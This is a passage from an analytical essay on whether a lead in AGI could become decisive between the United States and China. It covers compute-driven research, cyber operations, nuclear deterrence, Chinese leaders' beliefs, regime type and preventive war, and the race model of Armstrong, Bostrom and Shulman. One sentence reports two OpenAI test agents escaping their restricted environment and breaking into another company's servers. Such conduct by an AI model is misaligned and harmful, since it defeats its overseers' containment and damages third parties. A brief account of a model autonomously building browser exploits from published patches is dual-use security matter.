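The fourth and fifth mechanisms could each weaken the country that builds AGI first. Under the fifth, for instance, many people might lose their jobs and turn against their government. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically give either country dominance. It would have to do specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. In some cases it might not add to a country's power at all. A system that designs an excellent missile adds nothing to a country's strength until someone builds the missile, and adds little even then if an older missile would have served.

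### Compounding research

Models can't yet build their successors without human help, and Rhodium Group describes a dispute about what will happen once they can. Anthropic and many advocates of tight technology controls expect the leader to gain a decisive advantage, while Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia until November 2026, saw such systems as another step in ordinary development. Both companies have had money at stake, because tighter controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Nvidia sales.

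Parrack roughly estimates that 3.5 times the compute might make research 1.9 times as fast. Research speed rises more slowly than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If an American laboratory started three months ahead of its rival and kept that speed advantage for a year, it would end the year about 14 months ahead, measured at the rival's pace. If each country pooled all its compute, the United States would have nine times as much as its rival, and by the same rough rule American research would go about three times as fast.

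The measured gap has not widened in this way. AISI found that the gap in cyber capability narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 and has broadly held since, although American labs have had more compute throughout. The most likely explanation is imitation. Followers can read published research, train their models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation), or steal model weights and methods. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights or methods overnight, and thinks the labs are not on course to protect themselves against a state. Anthropic lists stopping distillation among the conditions for a commanding lead in 2028. These weaknesses support Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could dominate the losers completely.

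Compounding research could become decisive only if rivals could no longer keep up by imitating the leader. That could happen if the leader kept its best models and methods secret, or if progress became so fast that a stolen model was out of date before the thief could use it. In either case, comparisons of released models would be a poor guide to the gap when it mattered most.

Even if China stole the model, it would have fewer chips to run it on. With nine times as much compute, the United States could run about nine copies of an equally good system for each Chinese one. If each side also used an amount of compute equal to half of China's total for research, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China. Parrack thinks this would be enough to set several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker. It would be a large advantage in any contest that depends on the quantity of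 skilled work, though some contests depend on other things.

### Economic growth and slow adoption

Faster growth would add to the leader's power only gradually. Suppose two economies start out equal in size, and AI lets one grow by an extraordinary 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 5 per cent. The faster one would be 1.9 times as large as the other after three years and about 8.5 times as large after ten. A trailing state would have years to copy the technology, seek allies or strengthen its defences.

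James Fearon, whose bargaining model the previous section used, doubts that even an enormous economic advantage would be decisive against a nuclear power (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). His example is North Korea, which has a minuscule economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's. Before it had nuclear weapons, it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its arsenal now makes it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, though far richer, has not persuaded it to stop building weapons.

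Armed forces are also slow to absorb new technology. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how electricity changed warfare and concluded that general-purpose technologies have broad but delayed effects on military strength, because armies first need complementary inventions, new ways of organising and an industry that can supply them. Ding and Dafoe expect countries with a strong industrial base in the technology to gain the most, which is a reason to assess factories and skilled workers as well as laboratories when judging a lead.

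Advanced AI might shorten the delay. Aschenbrenner expects it to run factories that mass-produce weapons. Fearon replies that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires thousands of decisions about production and use, made by people and organisations with different goals and private information. More intelligence would speed up some of those decisions, but disputes over money and authority would remain. If he is right, the military effects of AGI depend heavily on which country can reorganise its defence industry, which may not be the country with the best model.

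### Cyber operations

Cyber operations avoid much of this delay because an attacker can use new software at once. A lead of months could therefore matter soonest there, but it may also be brief. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3, working alone, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, though it failed against Chrome. The model worked out the Firefox attacks by studying security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. A country that uses its lead to find and repair flaws may therefore reveal those flaws to its rivals, making anyone slow to install the repairs easier to attack.

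By June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were warning that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) rests on the belief that nobody can any longer restrict AI's cyber capabilities to benign users. A gap of six or seven months is still long enough for a damaging surprise attack. But an attack often reveals the weakness it exploits, which the victim can then repair.

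A lead in cyber operations would be decisive only if the attacker exploited the disruption before it ended. Fearon thinks that a state that could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications might gain a large advantage on the battlefield, at least briefly, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic. He also notes that when both sides have strong cyber capabilities, neither can be sure that its own equipment will work, which makes any complicated attack riskier. A cyberattack on a nuclear power's command systems would do only temporary damage, so disarming the country would then require physical attacks or the fall of its government.

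### Overcoming a second strike

A leading state could try to escape nuclear retaliation by destroying its rival's weapons before launch or by stopping them in flight. Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make either reliable. To destroy the weapons, the state would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores and hit them all at nearly the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Better analysis can't supply information that the sensors never collected, and no computer can predict which route a general will pick if he decides by tossing a coin in private.

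Even a very effective surprise attack could leave the attacker open to nuclear retaliation. Suppose the trailing state has 200 warheads, the attack has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each one, and missile defences stop nine in ten of the survivors. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is about one in three. Raising the attack's success rate to 99.9 per cent would cut this to about 2 per cent, but the attacker could hardly know which rate applied to its untested plan. The outcomes also might not be independent, since one flaw in the command system could disable many weapons together and one undetected submarine could save a large number of them.

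The defender can also make the task harder, even without AGI of its own. Fearon's list of countermeasures includes:

- decoys that overload the attacker's sensors;
- command systems with no connection to outside networks;
- missiles that change course unpredictably;
- submarines in large inland lakes, where enemy vessels cannot hunt them;
- nuclear devices hidden in advance near or inside the attacker's territory.

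The last of these would get round even a perfect missile shield. Fearon observes that smugglers bring in huge volumes of drugs despite great efforts to stop them. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

If the trailing state can still retaliate after a nuclear attack, a contest between nuclear powers resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker on the battlefield. A trailing regime fighting for its existence would be in a strong position, though it might still lose territory it cared less about. As the previous section showed, a state that can still do its rival serious harm after the shift in power often does better to wait.

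Fearon makes a strong case that AI could not make a disarming attack safe. The case is less complete for an attacker willing to accept some risk, since Patell and Guest's test requires only that the expected retaliation be bearable. Fearon thinks few leaders would find such a gamble worthwhile, and the record of nuclear powers so far gives this view some support.

Timing is a more serious difficulty, because new submarines take years to build and an intelligence explosion might take months. But the attacker would also need time to build sensors and interceptors, and its rival could deploy decoys or disperse existing weapons sooner. The outcome would depend on whose preparations went faster and on the size of the rival's arsenal at the start. Russia has a large arsenal, and China has been expanding its own rapidly.

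The main reply to Fearon is that, even if he is right about the technology, stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. Karl Mueller makes this argument in another chapter of the same volume. A government might take preventive action because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. Miles Brundage, a third contributor, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

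The reply is sound, but fear of losing a deterrent doesn't lead directly to war. A frightened government can first add warheads, hide them better or disconnect its command systems, and it has reason to attack only if it expects these measures to fail or come too late. The measures are also dangerous, and hidden bombs in foreign cities would make every crisis worse. Fearon acknowledges that arms racing and riskier nuclear postures could follow, and he worries more about two frightened states in a crisis than about a planned attack in peacetime.

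Nuclear weapons protect a regime less against its own people than against invasion. A threat of retaliation can deter an invading army, but it is hardly a credible response to persuasive messages from abroad. Amodei hopes that AI will help citizens undermine autocracies from within. Fearon considers it fanciful that AGI could persuade most people of whatever its owner wanted. He expects AI-assisted influence campaigns to produce more distrust and division, including in democracies. There is too little evidence to say whether autocracies or democracies would suffer more.

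### Why benchmark scores are not a balance of power

Benchmark scores do not measure the power of states, though they are often read that way. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55 on one of its indexes. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that this put it ahead of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all scored 53, and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. These scores alone would suggest that China had nearly caught up, but the United States had seven to nine times as much compute at the time, and American companies had stronger models in reserve.

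Scores also bunch together as tests get old. On a set of tests that the research firm SemiAnalysis used to compare models, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5. By then, OpenAI had released a more advanced kind of model, which reasons at length before answering. Near-equal scores on an old test show that the follower has caught up on what the test measures, but the leader may be ahead in abilities it doesn't measure.

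The error can also exaggerate a lead. A model that does far better on mathematics or programming doesn't give its country a matching advantage in submarines, allies or willingness to take risks. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) placed America's real advantage outside the models, as the models were converging. To judge power, an assessor needs to know how many copies of its models each side can run, what work they do, and whether that work weakens the other side's means of resistance.

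### Signs that a lead is turning decisive

Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable, so there might be no announcement or test result from which to date a decisive lead. Several developments together would be much better evidence than any one of them:

- The gap on private tests grows over several generations of models, even though followers still have access to published research and to the leader's products.
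- Outside evaluators with access to the leader's internal models find them pulling further and further ahead of the released ones.
- A rival obtains an advanced model by theft and remains far behind, because the leader has already replaced it.
- The leader's factories produce sensors, interceptors and other weapons much faster than in any earlier military build-up.
- The leader can repeatedly locate hidden nuclear forces in peacetime, and the other side's countermeasures cost more or take longer than the methods they are meant to defeat.

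By December 2026 there was public evidence for only some of these signs. METR's findings and the reports of powerful unreleased models are consistent with a growing internal lead, but the lag between released models was still only months, and nobody had shown that AI could find a well-hidden nuclear force. The last two signs deserve the most weight because they concern the ability to overcome resistance. A trailing government can only partly observe them, since it may see new factories and satellites without knowing how well the equipment works.

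## Judging what the authoritarian leadership believes and wants

A trailing government sees only part of its rival's lead, so its choice depends on what its leaders believe about the rest. The argument applies to China only if China's leaders believe that AGI is coming soon, that the country with the best AI could dictate terms to everyone else, and that the United States would use such power against them. There is much more evidence that they hold the last belief than that they hold the other two.

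Outsiders cannot read the leadership's private assessments, so they have to infer them from plans, spending, speeches and party journals. Evidence is useful only if it would be much more likely under one belief than under another. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor initially puts the chance that Chinese leaders expect a decisive American lead within a few years at 20 per cent. A speech in praise of international cooperation hardly matters, because leaders would give one whatever they believed. If the probability of such a speech is 0.90 when leaders expect a decisive lead and 0.95 when they don't, hearing it lowers the estimate to 19 per cent. But leaders who expected a decisive lead would probably gather the country's scarce chips into one national project. If the probability of seeing no such project is 0.3 when leaders expect a decisive lead and 0.9 when they don't, its absence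 lowers the estimate from 20 to 8 per cent.

### What Beijing plans and pays for

Chinese policy documents of 2025 and 2026 are mostly about putting AI to use. The main one is the AI+ Initiative, a programme for spreading AI through industry, science and public services. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that its goal is to integrate AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, but promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. The Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic than the English one, and translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

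In testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) argued that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. A month earlier, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he had written that Chinese developers were instead racing to get more out of limited computing power, to have people everywhere adopt their models, and to build AI into physical products. China is well suited to the last of these because it has deep supply chains for batteries, sensors and electric vehicles. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

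Chan's spending figures support the same conclusion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest $53 billion over three years. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of about $160 billion each, or nine times Alibaba's yearly rate. But low spending is ambiguous evidence, because American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy and investors offer them less capital. Spending would be just as low if the government badly wanted AGI but companies could not get the chips.

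How Beijing uses the chips it already has is a better guide to its beliefs. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise compute, which any serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, and a government that expected those models to lead to a decisive weapon would be unlikely to allow this. This could change. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists, noted media reports that access to Chinese open-source models might face some restrictions. If Beijing firmly restricted access and also pooled compute, that would be much stronger evidence than any speech that it had changed its mind.

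American export controls are enough to explain China's drive to make its own chips, so the drive is weak evidence that its leaders want superintelligence. Chan compares the drive to the Manhattan Project, and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls. But the controls cut Chinese companies off from equipment they depended on, and any government might respond by trying to end that dependence, whether it wanted the chips for superintelligence or for cars and factories.

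Chinese companies give AGI more weight than the plans do. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, collected interviews with a dozen specialists and found that the old certainty about China's lack of interest in AGI was weakening. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, was devoted to building AGI. The economist Martin Chorzempa, who calls himself an outlier, thinks Chinese firms are more committed to AGI and self-improving AI than most observers believe. These firms see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He nevertheless suspects that Chinese companies expect AGI but not superintelligence. A leadership that held this view might expect great economic change without fearing that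 a rival would become unstoppable.

Many Chinese scientists also expect a different route to AGI. Zilan Qian, whom Thompson quotes, finds that they tend to expect it to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans tend to expect software to start improving itself suddenly and very fast. On the Chinese view, a lead of a few months would not quickly become permanent, and a country with many factories would have time to catch up.

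### Xi's speeches and the party journals

Xi Jinping treats AI as very important. Yu (2026), the head of a state research academy, notes in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* that Xi has twice led Politburo study sessions on AI and calls its development a strategic question. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AI is now the technology China's leaders care about most. He added that they see it as a way to improve many industries, and that they judge new developments without assuming that AI is heading toward AGI.

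Xi's public statements fit that description. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was a "new engine of world economic growth", that it should stay "always under human control", and that it should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). His latest remarks, at the November summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen, were about growth. He urged business leaders to deepen cooperation on AI (Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*), and the next day he asked governments to encourage its "broad application" (Xi (2026), in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). He would probably have said much the same to these audiences even if he privately expected an intelligence explosion.

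Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reports a change of tone on 8 July, when Xi told China's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". But by "human control" he may mean more than preventing superintelligence from escaping its makers, which is the focus of Western debates. DigiChina's contributors suggest that the party uses the term broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI.

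Party publications have carried quite different views within a few months. Qiushi's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) is a set of June essays that the party theory journal's website republished from another magazine, Hongqi Wengao. One contributor described AI as a tool of production with no mind of its own. He warned that panic about machines replacing people, or blind worship of algorithms, could lead to strategic misjudgment. He also thought competition was moving from the size of models to their practical use, where China is strong. A reader who accepted this view would not conclude that China had to act before a democratic lead became decisive.

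In July two AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into another company's servers. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, wrote on Qiushi's website that loss of control was a real risk but not a reason to stop developing AI. The starkest article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), appeared in Qiushi itself in November. It warned that an intelligence explosion could give AI goals at odds with human expectations and might threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who cautions that readers may take it as the journal's own view. These articles contradict VandeHei's September claim that China does not worry about rogue AI.

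None of this shows that Chinese leaders expect an American victory in AI to be decisive. Qing fears that AI will escape everyone's control, which is as much a reason for agreement with Washington as for sabotage. President Trump later said, after meeting Xi at the APEC summit, that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of the meeting gave little detail.

Beijing may not share Silicon Valley's forecasts. An analyst who expects superintelligence in two years, and thinks it will settle the balance of power, cannot take for granted that Xi has drawn the same conclusion and is planning accordingly. Even Americans disagree. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Miles Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by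 the end of 2027. Chinese opinion also varies. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports the scholar Jiang Yuhao's argument that AI investment has not produced broad productivity gains outside the technology sector. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, takes superintelligence seriously enough to want it slowed down, as the title of China Daily's *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026) suggests.

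Beijing's present views could also change. Chinese leaders can read about the same breakthroughs as everyone else, and Qiushi's November article, which used unusually strong language for such an authoritative outlet, suggests that opinion can move quickly.

### Fear of American power

Evidence that Beijing distrusts American intentions is much easier to find. VandeHei reports that in September 2026 China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, publicly warned that AI could wage "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its "political security, institutional security and ideological security". Chen was concerned about the survival of party rule, and the influence campaigns he described would not require superintelligence. Qing blamed export controls and exclusive clubs of countries for the falling trust between great powers. American officials have given Beijing grounds for suspicion by declaring a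 race for "global dominance" in the first line of the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a Shanghai meeting said that this made it harder to argue for safety measures in China.

The most quotable Chinese statement, "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," is also among the easiest to overrate. Victor Gao made it at the Penang Peace Dialogue in Malaysia, as ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reported in September. Gao is vice-president of a think tank, the Centre for China and Globalisation, and does not speak for the government, although the headline presented his statement as a warning from China. He promised to deny dominance to other countries and did not claim it for China. The means he mentioned were also well short of war. He thought that open-source AI could undercut an American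 monopoly, and that China's hold on rare earths could limit America's ability to turn AI into weapons.

There is less evidence of what Russia's leaders believe. Vladimir Putin told students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world, which is very close to premise 2. He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned, as it shared nuclear technology. The remark is nine years old and was part of a talk to encourage young scientists, so it is poor evidence of what the Kremlin now expects. If Putin meant it literally, he would have strong reason to fear an American lead that Russia had little hope of overtaking.

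### From autocracy to global control

A government could hold all three beliefs and still want only to be left alone. The argument that it would want more starts from the weakness of one-party rule. An autocracy's citizens may compare their lives with those of people in free countries, and those countries shelter exiles, publish embarrassing news and support opposition movements. Powerful AI might carry these countries' message past any censor, as Amodei hopes. On this argument, the regime can never be secure while strong democracies exist, so it has to weaken them everywhere or control them.

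The early steps of this argument are plausible, and Chen's warning shows that senior officials take the danger seriously. Problems within China, including youth unemployment of 19 per cent, could also make unrest more likely. But a regime that fears foreign influence has easier ways to protect itself than ruling other countries. It can block foreign services, build its own AI and persuade other governments to treat interference as illegitimate. In *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss similarly argued that China had made the world safer for autocracies without being set on spreading its own system.

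China's diplomacy on AI fits this more limited aim. China has set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and in July Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes. He also asked governments to oppose placing "one country's security over that of others". These are the actions of a state that wants friends, customers and a large say in the rules. China might later want more, but these actions don't show that it plans to rule the world.

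The essay *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* goes further and argues that China is a more trustworthy power abroad than the United States. It compares America's many invasions and interventions since 1945 with China's far fewer. It also argues that if the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression, as Amodei concedes, the repression is not in itself a threat to other countries.

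The comparison helps correct the idea that a country's form of government determines how it behaves abroad, but it is less reliable as a forecast. The essay leaves out China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979 and its refusal to rule out force against Taiwan. More importantly, China has never had the power to dominate the world, so its past restraint can't show what it would do with a decisive advantage. Chinese promises are hard to believe for the same reason American ones are.

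It helps to ask whether the leaders fear for the state, the regime or the ruler, because each can survive or fall separately and a rival's lead in AI would threaten each differently.

| What is at stake | How a rival's lead could end it | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| The state's independence | Conquest, or terms backed by overwhelming force | A second strike, allies, geography |
| The regime, such as one-party rule | Revolt or a split in the elite, perhaps with foreign help | Censorship, policing, economic growth |
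| The ruler's hold on office | A coup or removal by colleagues | Control of the army and party, and avoiding visible failure |

When party colleagues removed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the regime and the state carried on without him. A ruler who can be removed this way might welcome a quiet concession to Washington that kept the country safe, or might reject it because colleagues would call it weakness. Global control would address most of the dangers such a ruler faces only indirectly. It would remove foreign threats to the state but not rivals inside the party, and a failed attempt could bring down the ruler, the regime and the state.

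### Regime type and preventive war

In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller compared how declining great powers had responded to rising ones and concluded that only non-democratic states had fought preventive wars against them. Declining democracies had accommodated democratic challengers and formed alliances against non-democratic ones. Schweller thought that democratic publics were unwilling to accept the sacrifices of a major war against a country that had not yet attacked them.

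If this pattern holds, a trailing China would be more dangerous than a trailing United States. But few democratic great powers have declined, so one or two different decisions could have changed the pattern. Jack Levy replied to Schweller in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008) that democracies do sometimes act on preventive motives, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The two positions can be reconciled, because Schweller was writing about major wars between great powers, while the Israeli strike was a single raid on a weaker country. Democracies may avoid major preventive wars and still be willing to carry out a raid to deny a weaker country a capability.

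The political scientist Jessica Weeks showed that autocracies also differ a great deal from one another. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), she sorted them by whether other members of the elite could hold the leader to account and whether that elite consisted of civilians or soldiers. She compared how often each type started military disputes with other states after the Second World War.

| Type of autocracy | Can the elite restrain the leader? | Weeks's finding |
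|---|---|---|
| Civilian party regime | Yes | No more belligerent than democracies |
| Military junta | Yes, but officers are readier to use force | More belligerent |
| Personal ruler, civilian or military | No | More belligerent |

Civilian officials who can lose their positions after a failed war have reason to restrain their leader. Military officers tend to be less sceptical of force than civilians are, and a personal ruler answers to nobody. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Weeks added that personal rulers did worse than other leaders in the wars they started and were less likely to lose office after a defeat.

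The last finding changes some of the earlier arithmetic, which assumed that a lost war always ended the regime. On that assumption, a government that wanted only to survive would wait unless it thought the risk from waiting was above 70 per cent. If the ruler expects to have an even chance of surviving a defeat, that threshold falls to 35 per cent. But defeat by a nuclear superpower would be much harder to survive than the defeats in Weeks's data, so China's threshold is probably closer to 70 per cent than to 35.

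China's place in this scheme is disputed. For decades after Mao Zedong died in 1976, China resembled a civilian party regime whose leaders shared power and retired on schedule. Xi has since removed the limit on presidential terms and taken a third term as party leader, which brings China closer to personal rule. Russia under Putin is a clearer example of personal rule. Weeks also counted military disputes of every kind, most of them much smaller than a preventive war, so her results describe a general readiness to use force rather than a response to a closing window of opportunity.

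### When officials hide bad news

A ruler who can ruin any subordinate tends to hear what subordinates think is safe to report. This can bias a decision about preventive war in either direction. Scientists and planners may hide how far behind the country's AI is, so the ruler underestimates the chance that the rival's lead will become decisive and is more inclined to wait. Generals may hide the weaknesses of the armed forces, so the ruler overestimates the chance of winning now and is more inclined to start a war.

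In the earlier example, where an attack has a 0.3 chance of success, the attacker's loss from fighting is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the ruler should fight only if the chance of a decisive lead is at least about 0.8. Suppose the generals instead report a 0.4 chance of success, and the ruler expects to keep those odds if the rival's lead turns out not to be decisive. The threshold then falls to about 0.57. If the true chance of a decisive lead is 0.6, the ruler attacks, whereas an honest briefing would have led to peace. If the scientists have also understated that chance as 0.4, the ruler waits, just as he would have if both groups had reported honestly.

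Some officials and companies gain by exaggerating a foreign threat. A security ministry can expect more money and authority if the leadership fears "cognitive warfare", and a chip company can expect larger subsidies if the leadership fears American control of chip supplies. An assessor should ask what each agency or company gains from its claims, and should not assume that reports to the leadership err only towards optimism. A ruler who knows about these incentives and distrusts every report is hardly better off, because he still cannot reliably tell whether time to act is really running out.

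Democratic governments also receive self-serving reports. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and asked for billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded the story was a sales pitch. In a democracy, other agencies, the press and political opponents can check such claims, but a personal ruler's government tends to lack these checks.

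### The uncertain years before AGI

Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone". Rivals cannot inspect each other's code, data or private computing clusters as easily as they can count missiles. Each therefore assumes the worst and builds up its own capabilities, which alarms the other. A state that fears meeting a stronger enemy later may decide to strike. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union, each deeply unsure about the other, went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

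Kreps concludes that faster progress could be safer if governments can observe it. Published test results, records of computing use and data centres' electricity use would let each side follow the other's progress. Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself dangerous because rushed competitors neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness from the governments least likely to offer it, and she acknowledges that China might see an advantage in secrecy.

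The bargaining model only partly supports her claim. Suppose the attacker's cost is 0.05 and the other numbers are as before, so that a leadership fights if it puts the chance of a decisive lead above about 0.61. A leadership that puts it at 0.7 will attack while it is uncertain. If it could learn the truth first, it would attack only if the lead really was decisive, which by its own estimate would reduce the chance of war from 100 to 70 per cent. A leadership that puts the chance at 0.3 will wait while it is uncertain, and learning the truth would raise the chance of war from zero to 30 per cent, as long as an attack could still succeed by then.

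Openness therefore calms a government that is already badly frightened, but it may alarm one that isn't. Most of the evidence from 2026 indicates that Beijing is suspicious of American intentions but not convinced that AI will soon settle the balance of power. Giving such a government convincing proof that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead would be more dangerous than leaving it in doubt.

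## Racing to get the decisive technology first

A government that distrusts Washington but is unsure how much AI will matter can hedge by trying to build the strongest systems itself. This is the only early move open to an autocracy that could plausibly lead to global control.

### What global control would take

A state that wanted to control the world would have to neutralise every other nuclear arsenal, compel every major economy to obey it, and keep doing both indefinitely. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so China would have to deal with eight other arsenals, including Russia's. Even if it had a 90 per cent chance of disarming each one, independently of the others, it would have only a 43 per cent chance of disarming all eight, and a single failure could lead to the destruction of several Chinese cities.

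Economic control would be almost as hard. China produces less than a fifth of the world's output at market exchange rates. To control the rest, it would have to occupy the United States, the European Union, Japan and India, or coerce them with credible threats. China has hardly any military bases abroad. Russia has a larger nuclear arsenal than China, but in 2022 it failed to take Kyiv, the capital of a much weaker country on its own border.

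Control would also have to last. If a world government had a 1 per cent chance of losing power each year, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century.

No autocracy can gain global control with its present forces. Attacking American data centres might slow a rival, and conquering Taiwan might bring regional dominance, but neither would disarm the other nuclear powers. Only a technology that overcame this and the other obstacles could make global control feasible, so a serious bid for control has to start with trying to get that technology first.

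### Whether a world regime would last

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a world dictatorship might be very durable. He was writing about totalitarian regimes, which use terror to remake their subjects' behaviour. The main ones did not last long, but Caplan thinks they could have. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and communist rule was very secure even while they starved millions of people. Their regimes softened when less committed leaders took over, such as Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union and Deng Xiaoping in China.

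Caplan's explanation is that these regimes existed alongside freer countries. Senior officials were especially likely to visit foreign countries, and they lost faith in their own system when they saw that people there were richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas. Eventually it may fall so far behind that other states can remove it at little risk.

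A world regime would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no better-run country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without being overtaken. Caplan adds that new technology might solve the succession problem. A party could use brain scans or genetic tests to exclude sceptics, or extend its leader's life indefinitely. He expects better surveillance to matter less, because these regimes could already suppress dissent among ordinary people, and the main threat came from doubters at the top.

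Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more. His estimate fell to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25 per cent if only one country remained. He admits that these numbers involve a lot of guesswork, but they show how much he thinks the risk depends on outside rivals.

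Two of Caplan's footnotes weaken the case for applying this argument to present-day China. He counts China since Deng as authoritarian, meaning that the regime monopolises politics but leaves much of ordinary life alone. He notes that such regimes have been quite durable, and that many provide reasonable prosperity, so their officials find contact with richer countries only mildly demoralising. A regime of this kind can live alongside democracies, so it has much less to gain from abolishing them than Stalin's or Mao's would have had.

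Caplan also doubted that a technological breakthrough would lead to world government. Nick Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a country or bloc might use a breakthrough in a field such as AI to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that the first mover could keep its monopoly long enough to do this. An intelligence explosion would weaken this reply, because the first mover might then need a monopoly for only a few months.

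Other objections concern how long a world regime would survive. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of collapse. A world regime would face no foreign wars, but its officials could still fight over who ruled next and its provinces could still break away. One successful breakaway state might be enough to restore the comparison that Caplan thinks undermines such regimes. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that even if a totalitarian takeover of a world government is very unlikely at any one time, the risk adds up over centuries. The chance that a world dictatorship will collapse or liberalise also adds up over time.

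Even if Caplan is right, he has shown only that global control would be valuable to a totalitarian regime that already had it. Whether a government should seek it depends on its chances of winning the race and on what happens if it loses.

### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race to build AI in which teams can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

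A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A regime that expected the winner to overthrow it would see a rival's success in roughly this way.

Take two teams with e and μ both equal to 1, neither of which knows how capable it or its rival is. Suppose that both choose a safety level of 0.5:

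1. If one team cuts its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth about 0.5 to it, so it gains about 0.005.
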